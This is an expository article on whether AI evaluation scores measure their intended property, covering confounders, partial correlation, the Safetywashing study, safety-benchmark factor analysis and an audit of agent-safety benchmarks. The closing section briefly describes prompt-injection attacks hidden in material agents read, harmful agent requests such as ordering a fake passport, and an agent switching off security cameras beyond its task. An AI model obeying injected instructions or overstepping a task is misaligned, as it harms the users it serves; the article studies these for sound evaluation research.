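# Conditioning on confounders to test whether evaluation scores reflect the measured property

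## Confounders, stratification and regression in testing what a score measures

Developers and regulators judge AI models largely by evaluations, which are sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. A published evaluation is called a benchmark. Most evaluations are named after a property, such as reasoning, honesty or safety, that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and anxiety. They call such a property a construct, and "construct validity" is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct.

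A score can be perfectly repeatable and still fail to measure the intended property. Models that do well on an honesty test may simply be more capable, write longer answers, or cope better with multiple-choice questions. One way to check is to hold the suspected variable fixed and re-examine the differences that made the score seem meaningful. Statisticians call this conditioning on the variable, or adjusting for it. Such checks are often needed. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models and found recurring weaknesses in tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw from them.

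Running more test items does not cure the problem. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write a model's result on item *i* as a sum:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here θ is the model's true capability on the item and ε is random noise. The terms in between are systematic shifts: *s* from the item's wording, *r* from settings such as how randomly the model chooses words, and *g* from the surrounding context. Averaging over many items reduces the noise but not any shift that the items share. If that shift is larger for some models than for others, it biases every comparison between those models.

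### Three accounts of construct validity

In the classic paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that tie it to other constructs and to things people can observe, which they call a nomological network. Validating a test means deriving predictions from this network and checking them. In their invented example, a measure X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association.) X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since either would explain the sweating. A measure of anxiety should also correlate with peers' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, and X does, at 0.45 and 0.68. A measure of ambition should correlate with social class and vocational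 aims, but X's correlations with these are negligible. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones because they rule out ambition as the explanation.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) made this into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring one trait. Discriminant evidence is that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Both are necessary because every test is a "trait-method unit", and two tests may agree only because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for several traits, each measured by several methods, and compare the correlations. Two measures of one trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method. The pattern of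 correlations among the traits should also be similar whatever the method.

Their standard example of failure is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests (memory, comprehension and vocabulary) correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. They correlated at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 with their counterparts in a test of general mental alertness. These correlations gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate dimension.

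Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in AI benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Rankings from capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings from benchmarks for the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a scoring format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. The accuracy score of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks.

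A likely reason is model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that a model's size, its number of adjustable parameters, predicts performance so strongly that the usual statistical methods for extracting "capabilities" from benchmark results extract stand-ins for size instead. Populations of human test-takers have no comparable variable. Convergent evidence is therefore easy to find for language models, since almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the model panel, the set of models in the analysis, mixes small and large ones. Correlations that remain after holding size or general capability fixed are much more informative.

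A third account rejects correlation as the basis of validity. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), sets out the reasoning at length. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, since both depend on the discharge and its distance, but a sound meter does not measure light. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales do not measure height.

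This definition is stricter than the other two because no correlation, adjusted or not, can amount to validity, but looser because the attribute need not be the only cause of the score. Borsboom says explicitly that validity has no degrees and that item bias has no direct bearing on it. A safety score would count as valid even if nine tenths of its variation came from capability and one tenth from safety. Someone choosing between two models needs to know how much comes from capability, but Borsboom leaves that question to technical psychometrics.

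Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks the causal account is too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and research into models' internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or facts about Paris. He prefers the network account. Borsboom had objected that psychology's networks are too sparse to identify any one construct, but Freiesleben replies that researchers can easily run another test on the same model, which they cannot do with people. He adds that if a causal structure does exist, it will produce systematic correlations, so fit with the network is at least a necessary condition.

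That seems right as far as evidence goes. But it is hard to choose what to adjust for without making causal assumptions, because a table of correlations doesn't show which variables are safe to hold fixed.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder is a third variable that influences both of the quantities under comparison, and so can make them move together without either causing the other. Model size does this to pairs of benchmark scores:

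```
mathematics score  ←  model size  →  reading score
```

Larger models tend to do better at both mathematics and reading, so the two scores will correlate across models of different sizes even if skill at mathematics contributes nothing to reading. Comparing models of equal size removes the part of the correlation that size produces.

A mediator lies on the causal path from the property to the score. Suppose a test of instruction-following gives credit only for replies in the format the prompt asked for:

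```
instruction-following  →  replies in the right format  →  score
```

A researcher who compares only models with the same share of well-formed replies removes much of the variation the test is meant to measure. The score differences will therefore shrink, but this is not evidence against the test.

A variable's role depends on the question, even when the data are the same. In Kearns's proposed model, size affects capabilities, which in turn affect benchmark results. A researcher estimating how much size matters for results should not control for capability, because it is the mediator. A researcher testing whether two results share anything beyond size should hold size fixed.

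A collider is a variable that both quantities influence, and here adjustment does damage. Take a leaderboard that lists any model scoring high on safety or on capability:

```
safety score  →  place on the leaderboard  ←  capability score
```

Suppose there are 100 models, 25 in each combination of high and low safety and capability, so that the two properties are unrelated. The leaderboard leaves out the 25 that are low on both. Half of the 50 high-capability models on the list are high on safety, compared with all 25 of the low-capability models. A reader of the leaderboard would wrongly conclude that capability comes at the expense of safety, when the pattern results from leaving out those 25 models. Studying only the listed models conditions on a collider, inclusion on the leaderboard, even if no one runs a regression.

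### Three questions about a third variable

Checking whether a third variable predicts the score takes only the two sets of numbers for a panel of models. If the prediction is close, the third variable alone can nearly reproduce the ranking. Whether that counts against the score depends on the construct. Cronbach and Meehl work through a case in which "creativity" is by definition independent of knowledge. If a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (0.40²) of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, 36% (0.60²) is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which would then lie between 36% and 84%.

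That argument depends on the definition. If more capable models are in fact more honest, a good honesty test should correlate with capability, so the squared correlation does not measure how much of the score's variance is irrelevant to honesty. A correlation near zero is easier to interpret because it means the third variable does not explain the ranking of the models tested.

Another check is whether the score still predicts an outside criterion once the third variable is fixed. The criterion is an outcome the score should forecast, such as how often a model misleads people in ordinary use. If the score still predicts that outcome among models of equal capability, it contains information that the capability number lacks, though that information might come from yet another shared cause. If it no longer does, the score is redundant for that criterion and that panel of models. A redundant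 score can still be valid, just as a sound meter still measures thunder even when an exact reading of the lightning means it adds nothing to an estimate of the storm's distance.

A score may be biased if groups that are equal on the property still score differently. Psychometricians have a standard test for this in single items, called differential item functioning. Borsboom says an item is biased if responses to it still depend on group membership when the underlying attribute is held fixed. A gap between two groups does not show bias by itself, because the groups may differ in ability. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call this gap "impact" and distinguish it from differential functioning.

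Since nobody can observe the attribute, testers usually match people on their total score. This is stratification, which means splitting the data into groups that share a value of the third variable and comparing within each. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied an existing method for contingency tables to the task. At each level *k* of the total score, the tester counts right and wrong answers to the item in the two groups: *A* right and *B* wrong in one, *C* right and *D* wrong in the other, *N* in all. A weighted combination of the levels gives a single odds ratio:

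$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that matched test-takers in the two groups have the same odds of success. If, at one level, 30 of 40 in the first group answer correctly and 20 of 40 in the second, the ratio at that level is (30 × 20)/(10 × 20) = 3. The groups can be two populations of students or two families of language models.

A ratio far from 1 shows that the item depends on something that separates the groups besides their total scores. A ratio of 1 rules out only uneven treatment, since an item can measure the wrong thing in the same way for everyone. Matching on total score also misses a handicap that affects every item equally, because the handicap lowers the total too. If one model family handles multiple choice badly and the whole test is multiple choice, no single item will reveal the problem.

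### A stratification worked through

Suppose researchers build a detector to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, which come from ordinary use. It flags 95% of multiple-choice prompts and 5% of free-text prompts, whether they are test or deployment prompts. In the researchers' collection, 90% of test prompts and 10% of deployment prompts are multiple choice. With 1,000 prompts of each type, the counts are as follows:

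| Prompt format | Test prompts | Flagged | Deployment prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 900 | 855 (95%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Free text | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

Within each format, the detector flags both kinds at the same rate. The 72-point gap in the bottom row, 86% against 14%, looks like success but comes entirely from the mix of formats. If each kind were split evenly between the formats, the detector would flag 50% of both.

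Format may be a mediator here rather than a confounder, because people may choose multiple choice because they are writing a test, which puts format on a path from purpose to flag. The arithmetic is the same either way, and so is the practical conclusion that this detector can pick up purpose only through format. It will miss 95% of the prompts in a free-text test and flag 95% of the prompts in a user's multiple-choice homework.

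The comparison works only because each format contains both test and deployment prompts. If every test prompt had been multiple choice and every deployment prompt free text, there would have been nothing to compare within a format, and no statistical technique could have fixed that without guessing. The strata are also worth reading one by one before averaging, because a difference of +10 points in one format and −10 in the other averages to zero when the two count equally, even though the detector is responding to purpose in both, in opposite directions. The zero in the table applies to this collection of prompts, and how far it generalizes depends on how the researchers chose them.

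Stratification is useful because it assumes almost nothing about how the third variable acts, but it needs a lot of data. Two thousand prompts are easy to split by two formats. Splitting Desai and colleagues' 53 models into five bands of capability would leave ten or eleven in each, and splitting those again by developer would leave one or two per group. For a panel of that size, the practical tools are regression and correlation, which pool the data by assuming a shape for the relationship.

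### Regression and partial correlation

The ordinary correlation, named after Pearson, measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line:

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of values, so it measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the models. If four models score 10, 20, 30 and 90 on a test and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a criterion, Spearman's correlation is exactly 1 because the order is the same on both. Pearson's is about 0.90 because the last model is not on the straight line through the other three. Desai and colleagues use Spearman's because they compare rankings.

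Both figures depend on the panel of models as well as on the test. In Borsboom's extreme case, a metre stick measures a set of rods of equal length perfectly well, but the correlation between reading and length is zero because the lengths don't vary. The open models in Desai and colleagues' panel range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Correlations across so wide a range will tend to be higher than correlations among a handful of leading models, even on the same benchmarks.

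Regression fits an equation that predicts one variable from several others at once, for example

criterion = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × capability + error.

In regression adjustment, the coefficient *b* is the expected difference in the criterion between two models that differ by one point on the score but have the same capability. Few pairs of models in the data will match exactly on capability, so the regression uses the fitted line to estimate this difference. If the true relationship is curved, the adjustment won't remove all of capability's influence, and some of what remains may show up in *b*.

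Partial correlation expresses the same adjustment as a single number between −1 and 1. For capability it works like this: predict the score from capability with a straight line and keep the errors of prediction, do the same for the criterion, and correlate the two sets of errors. The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it. With *x* for the score, *y* for the criterion and *z* for the third variable,

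$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose a safety score correlates 0.60 with a criterion. A general capability score, a single number built from several capability benchmarks, correlates 0.80 with the safety score and 0.75 with the criterion. The partial correlation between the safety score and the criterion, controlling for capability, has a numerator of 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0 and a denominator of √(0.36 × 0.4375), about 0.40, so it is 0. If we regress the criterion on both scores, with all three variables in units of their own standard deviation, the coefficient is 0.75 for capability and 0 for the safety score.

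The partial correlation is sensitive to the correlations used to calculate it. If the first correlation had been 0.70, the partial correlation would have been about 0.25. A first correlation of 0.50 would have made it about −0.25, meaning that among equally capable models, those with better safety scores would have done slightly worse on the criterion. With a few dozen models, a correlation could easily differ by 0.10 by chance. An imperfect measure of capability would also distort the partial correlation, because adjusting for that measure removes only part of capability's influence.

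A partial correlation of zero after adjusting for capability has at least two possible explanations. Capability might drive both the safety score and the criterion while safety itself has no effect. Or the score might measure a real property that improves the criterion entirely through capability, in which case the adjustment has removed a genuine effect. Adjustment can also produce an association where there was none. If two variables with a correlation of exactly 0 both influence a third, and each has a correlation of 0.60 with it, their partial correlation controlling for the third is (0 − 0.36)/0.64, or about −0.56.

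## Safety benchmarks compared with a general capability score

Capability affects almost every benchmark result, so it is the first confounder to suspect in a safety score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made checking for this confounder prominent. The title refers to misrepresenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. If a safety benchmark mostly follows capability, a developer can train a larger model, report a higher safety score, and take credit for safety progress without doing any safety work.

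The study's individual figures come from an older generation of models, but researchers can apply its method to any panel. The main panel consists of 26 chat models with downloadable weights, from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral, Falcon and Qwen 1.5. A second panel has 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained for conversation. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o, one of the leading closed models of 2024, it scored clearly above all the open chat models, and developers have since surpassed GPT-4o too.

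### Building the capability score

The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues use twelve benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical exam questions and commonsense reasoning. They standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate the result.

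They then calculate the table's first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If *B* is the standardised table and *w* the list of weights, model *i* gets the score

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

With two benchmarks that correlate at 0.80, the weights are equal and the component explains (1 + 0.80)/2 = 90% of the total variance. With *b* benchmarks that all correlate with each other at *r*, it explains (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b*.

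The component explained 70.8% of the variance for the 26 chat models and 78.3% for the base models. These shares mostly restate how well the benchmarks agree. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675 for the chat models, and twelve benchmarks that all correlated at exactly that level would give a share of 70.2%. The calculation doesn't explain why the benchmarks agree. Model size, training data and practice at answering test questions could all contribute. It also doesn't establish how well the component measures capability.

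One dimension also dominates the scores of newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single number calculated from 39 benchmarks predicts a model's individual results very well.

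In the last step, Ren and colleagues make higher scores mean safer on every safety benchmark, then calculate the Spearman correlation between each benchmark's scores and the capability score across the panel. They report correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means a correlation of 0.822.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judgements about everyday moral situations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
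| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions (multiple choice) | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% |

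TruthfulQA correlates more strongly with the capability score than MATH does, even though MATH, a set of competition problems, is one of the benchmarks used to compute the score. MATH's correlation is only 61.5%. GPQA's correlation is unsurprising because it consists of hard science questions. It is included among the safety benchmarks because its creators proposed it for experiments on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Correlations with the amount of computation used in training show a similar pattern: 81.6% for ETHICS, 83.1% for TruthfulQA and −66.8% for sycophancy, but only 2.8% for CrowS-Pairs.

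Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities, or how a model tends to behave. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability, and their results on the bias benchmark BBQ support the warning. The correlation is −37.3% on the version of BBQ where the passage is too ambiguous to answer from, and 76.8% on the version where the passage contains the answer.

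### The 40% threshold

Ren and colleagues compare these numbers with two others. Mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests with much the same purpose, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low. They do not explain how they chose this threshold, which is almost two standard deviations below the capability benchmarks' average.

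A panel of 26 models is too small to justify a sharp cutoff at 40%. Even if the models were independent, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7. Eight of them are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes, so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Parts of a single benchmark can also fall on different sides of the cutoff. ETHICS as a whole has a correlation of 82.2%, but its questions on deontology, or duties, have a correlation of 38.8%. HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up content, ranges from 18% on question answering to 89% on dialogue.

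The threshold has no lower limit either, so it counts strongly negative correlations as low. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Ren and colleagues score it so that fewer correct answers count as safer. Its three parts correlate with capability at −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0%. A developer can't use WMDP for safetywashing, because a more capable model will look worse on it. But capability predicts how models rank on its biological questions more closely than how they rank on ETHICS. To find out whether a score measures anything besides capability, one should ignore the sign of the correlation, as Desai and colleagues do when they test whether a benchmark belongs under a different label. With the sign ignored, sycophancy's correlation with capability (−66.8%) is as strong as the average capability benchmark's correlation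 with its neighbours.

Desai and colleagues found a similar result in a newer panel, where benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, including WMDP and a sycophancy test, correlate strongly and negatively with capability benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A capable model that refuses many questions will therefore score low on WMDP even if it knows the answers, so including many such models in a panel could weaken the correlation.

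### Calibration and the Brier score

The clearest result in *Safetywashing* concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its success rate. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error compares each level of confidence with the share of right answers at that level. Lower scores are better on both measures.

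Let *C* be the model's confidence in its chosen answer and π the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Right answers contribute a squared gap of (1 − *C*)² and wrong ones *C*², so the average at that confidence is

$$\pi(1-C)^2 + (1-\pi)C^2 = (\pi - C)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$$

Averaging over all levels of confidence splits the Brier score in two:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\pi - C)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(1-\pi)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

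RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone. The refinement term has nothing to do with whether confidence is too high or too low, and it shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right. Two invented models show the effect:

| Model | Right answers | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
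| A | 60% | always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 95% | always 80% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Model B has a much better Brier score than model A because it is more often right, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is not.

Ren and colleagues calculate the Brier score over all the answer options, not just the chosen one, but they explain their results by this decomposition. They flip the signs so that higher means better calibrated. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the correlation with accuracy is 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures are 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score also correlates more strongly with accuracy on other tests, but RMS calibration error isn't always nearly independent of accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, its correlation with accuracy is 47.9%, which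 is above Ren and colleagues' own threshold. That correlation falls to −7.0% after temperature tuning, which rescales a model's confidence without changing its answers.

Leaving out the refinement term controls for accuracy by construction, without the need to measure capability or assume that its influence is linear. This removes only the part of the score that accuracy contributes through the formula. If more accurate models are also better calibrated, RMS calibration error will still correlate with accuracy, but the correlation will come from the models rather than the formula.

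Comparing several calibration techniques on a single model can also help separate calibration from accuracy, because accuracy then changes little and differences in the Brier score come mostly from calibration. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep following such conventions. They note that early research on recognising corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general performance, but later work returned to metrics that did not. They would rather build the control into the benchmark.

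*The MASK Benchmark (2025)* separates honesty from factual accuracy by comparing what a model asserts under pressure with what it says it believes when asked neutrally, so ignorance alone does not count as dishonesty. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with factual accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Excluding accuracy from the definition of honesty therefore changed the direction of the correlation with scale but did not remove it.

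### What the correlation leaves open

Except in the calibration case, *Safetywashing* measures association with capability without conditioning on it. The correlation of 0.82 between ETHICS and capability leaves about a third of the variation in the ETHICS ranking unexplained (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). That third could reflect moral judgement, noise, or skill with the question format. The panel would have allowed at least a rough comparison of models with similar capability. For example, Qwen 1.5 72B Chat scores 0.76 on capability and Mistral 7B Instruct scores 0.72, so a large difference between their ETHICS scores would need another explanation. With an outside measure of safe behaviour, researchers could also calculate partial correlations, as *Safety, or Just Capability? (2026)* did for benchmarks of AI agents.

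The high correlation could mean that ETHICS mainly tests reading comprehension, or that more capable models are better at recognising moral considerations. It could also arise because developers who can afford the largest models spend the most on safety training, which would make the developer's budget a confounder. The base models are evidence against this third explanation, since ETHICS still correlates with capability at 70.3% and TruthfulQA at 69.7% in models that have had no fine-tuning for conversation. The study does not distinguish between the first two explanations.

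Shared format could also raise the correlations, as Campbell and Fiske's argument about trait-method units would predict. In eight of the twelve capability benchmarks, the model chooses between given options, as it does in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. When Ren and colleagues had chat models write their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, the correlation between truthfulness and capability fell from 81.2% to 32.8%. But a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment, and when the score also included how informative the answers were, the correlation rose to 72.9%. So format seems to explain little of the TruthfulQA result.

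Format matters more across benchmarks in general. Desai and colleagues regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two share a concept and whether they share a format. When they divided formats into three kinds, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept had no positive effect. Part of the difference between "knowledge" and "propensity" benchmarks could therefore come from how they are scored.

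Low correlations are even harder to interpret. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would do very well on this test, since its expected correlation with capability is zero. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, and they repeat this point when discussing the bias benchmarks. The CrowS-Pairs correlation changes sign, from −31.6% among base models to 28.5% among chat models. Fine-tuning may have changed the relationship, but with so few models, both figures are also compatible with no relationship.

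*PropensityBench (2025)*, which tests whether models resort to unsafe actions in agent tasks, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It concludes that capability and safety are largely decoupled. The low correlation is weak evidence of independence, because the LMArena rating is an imperfect measure of capability. *Safetywashing* treats the same website (then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena) as an alignment benchmark and reports that its correlation with the capability score is 62.1%.

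### The argument from differential progress

Ren and colleagues answer the objection that safety may really improve with capability. They want safety research to make differential progress, meaning improvements in safety beyond those that come with general capability. If a benchmark captures a desirable property but correlates highly with capability, the property will probably improve as developers scale up their models, so safety researchers should work on problems that scaling will not fix. This argument applies whether the benchmark is a disguised capability test or a faithful measure of something that capability improves.

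This seems largely right as advice on where to put research effort. It also explains why they care about the sign of the correlation, since sycophancy and hazardous knowledge get worse with scale and therefore need deliberate work. They add that overall risk may rise even as many safety scores improve, because a more truthful model may also know more about weapons.

The advice assumes that the correlations will persist, but they come from models that developers trained in a particular way at a particular time and may not hold for the next generation. Ren and colleagues also look at the slope, because a rank correlation would equal 1 even if each more capable model were safer by only a hundredth of a point. MACHIAVELLI scores, for instance, hardly change across the panel despite the correlation of −49.9%.

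More importantly, the argument concerns whether scaling or safety research deserves credit for a higher score, not what the score measures. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how truthful it is, and doesn't much care where its truthfulness came from. Ren and colleagues' data show that a benchmark highly correlated with general capability would be a poor way to track differential progress, but they go further than this evidence when they write that such a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes".

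### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Another approach is to look for structure among the safety benchmarks themselves. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' abilities and the properties of the items together. In the version they use, the probability that model *m* gives the safe response to item *j* is

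$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. "Ability" is a technical term, and high ability may just mean a strong tendency to refuse.

They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models with complete data. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of unobserved variables that could account for the correlations between benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

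HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which score models higher for refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89 and belong to a factor that the study calls refusal strictness. OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the opposite end of that factor, and its correlations with the other two benchmarks are between −0.67 and −0.77. A second factor, truthfulness, is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). The third factor, contextual harm, correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

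The evidence against a single factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. One standard criterion for the number of factors supports three, but a variant of it supports two, as does one of the criteria that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues apply to a model of the individual items. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. An average of the eight benchmarks is therefore hard to interpret, since a model can raise it by refusing more requests of every kind. Desai and colleagues also found that refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.42.

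These results don't separate safety from capability, because the study includes no capability benchmarks or capability score. Capability alone probably doesn't explain the results on all eight benchmarks, since one factor should then have been enough. But any one of the factors could still mostly reflect capability. Truthfulness is the obvious candidate, because TruthfulQA closely followed capability in the older panel. The other benchmark on that factor, Do-Not-Answer, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so the name "truthfulness" describes only part of the factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor names summaries of statistical patterns, not validated constructs.

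To settle the matter, researchers would need capability scores for the same 134 models. They could then correlate each factor with capability, or remove the part of each benchmark that capability predicts and repeat the factor analysis. Desai and colleagues did not adjust their data for general ability, but they propose a similar step for future work on it, which is to remove the first principal component of all the benchmarks before comparing them. Calculating that component from capability benchmarks alone would be safer. If safety benchmarks are included, the component could contain some of what those benchmarks have in common, and removing it would then remove part of the property under study.

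## Agent-safety benchmarks after adjusting for knowledge tests

A partial correlation needs an outside criterion as well as a capability score. *Safetywashing* had no such criterion, but *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit by Youting Wang and four co-authors, has three. It covers benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and databases for multi-step tasks. A developer choosing a model for an agent may compare candidates on a single safety score. The audit examines whether different benchmarks would lead to the same choice, and whether their scores predict anything that knowledge tests do not.

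### Four agent-safety benchmarks

One of the four benchmarks, *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), tests judgement rather than action. The model under test labels each of 569 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. In one record, a user leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too.

The others test what the model itself does. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a user might ask for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews might tell the agent to book an appointment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests resistance to the same attack in simulated email, messaging, travel and banking systems, and checks their final state to see whether the attack succeeded. In *AgentHarm*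 (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the user openly asks for something harmful, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport. Its harm score is the fraction of each task's grading criteria that the agent meets, averaged over tasks.

Less capable models can appear safer on these benchmarks, whereas on ETHICS more capable models could appear safer. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that, within a model family, more capable models that don't refuse get higher harm scores. Wang and colleagues define AgentHarm safety as one minus the harm score, so a model that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe.

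The audit's main panel has 22 models that nine developers released in 2024–25, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, all of them older than today's leading models. Not every model completed every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Items used | Score (higher is safer) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 records | Specificity, balanced accuracy or F1 | 21 |
| InjecAgent | 300 cases | Share of attacks resisted, among valid outputs | 22 |
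| AgentHarm | 44 tasks | One minus the harm score | 19 |
| AgentDojo | 100 cases | Share of attacks resisted | 5 |

Specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. AgentDojo's five models are too few for a useful correlation.

The capability score is simpler than the principal component in *Safetywashing*. It is the average of each model's standardised results on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Wang and colleagues ran both tests under one protocol instead of using developers' published figures. They call the score a static-knowledge composite because neither test involves planning or tool use.

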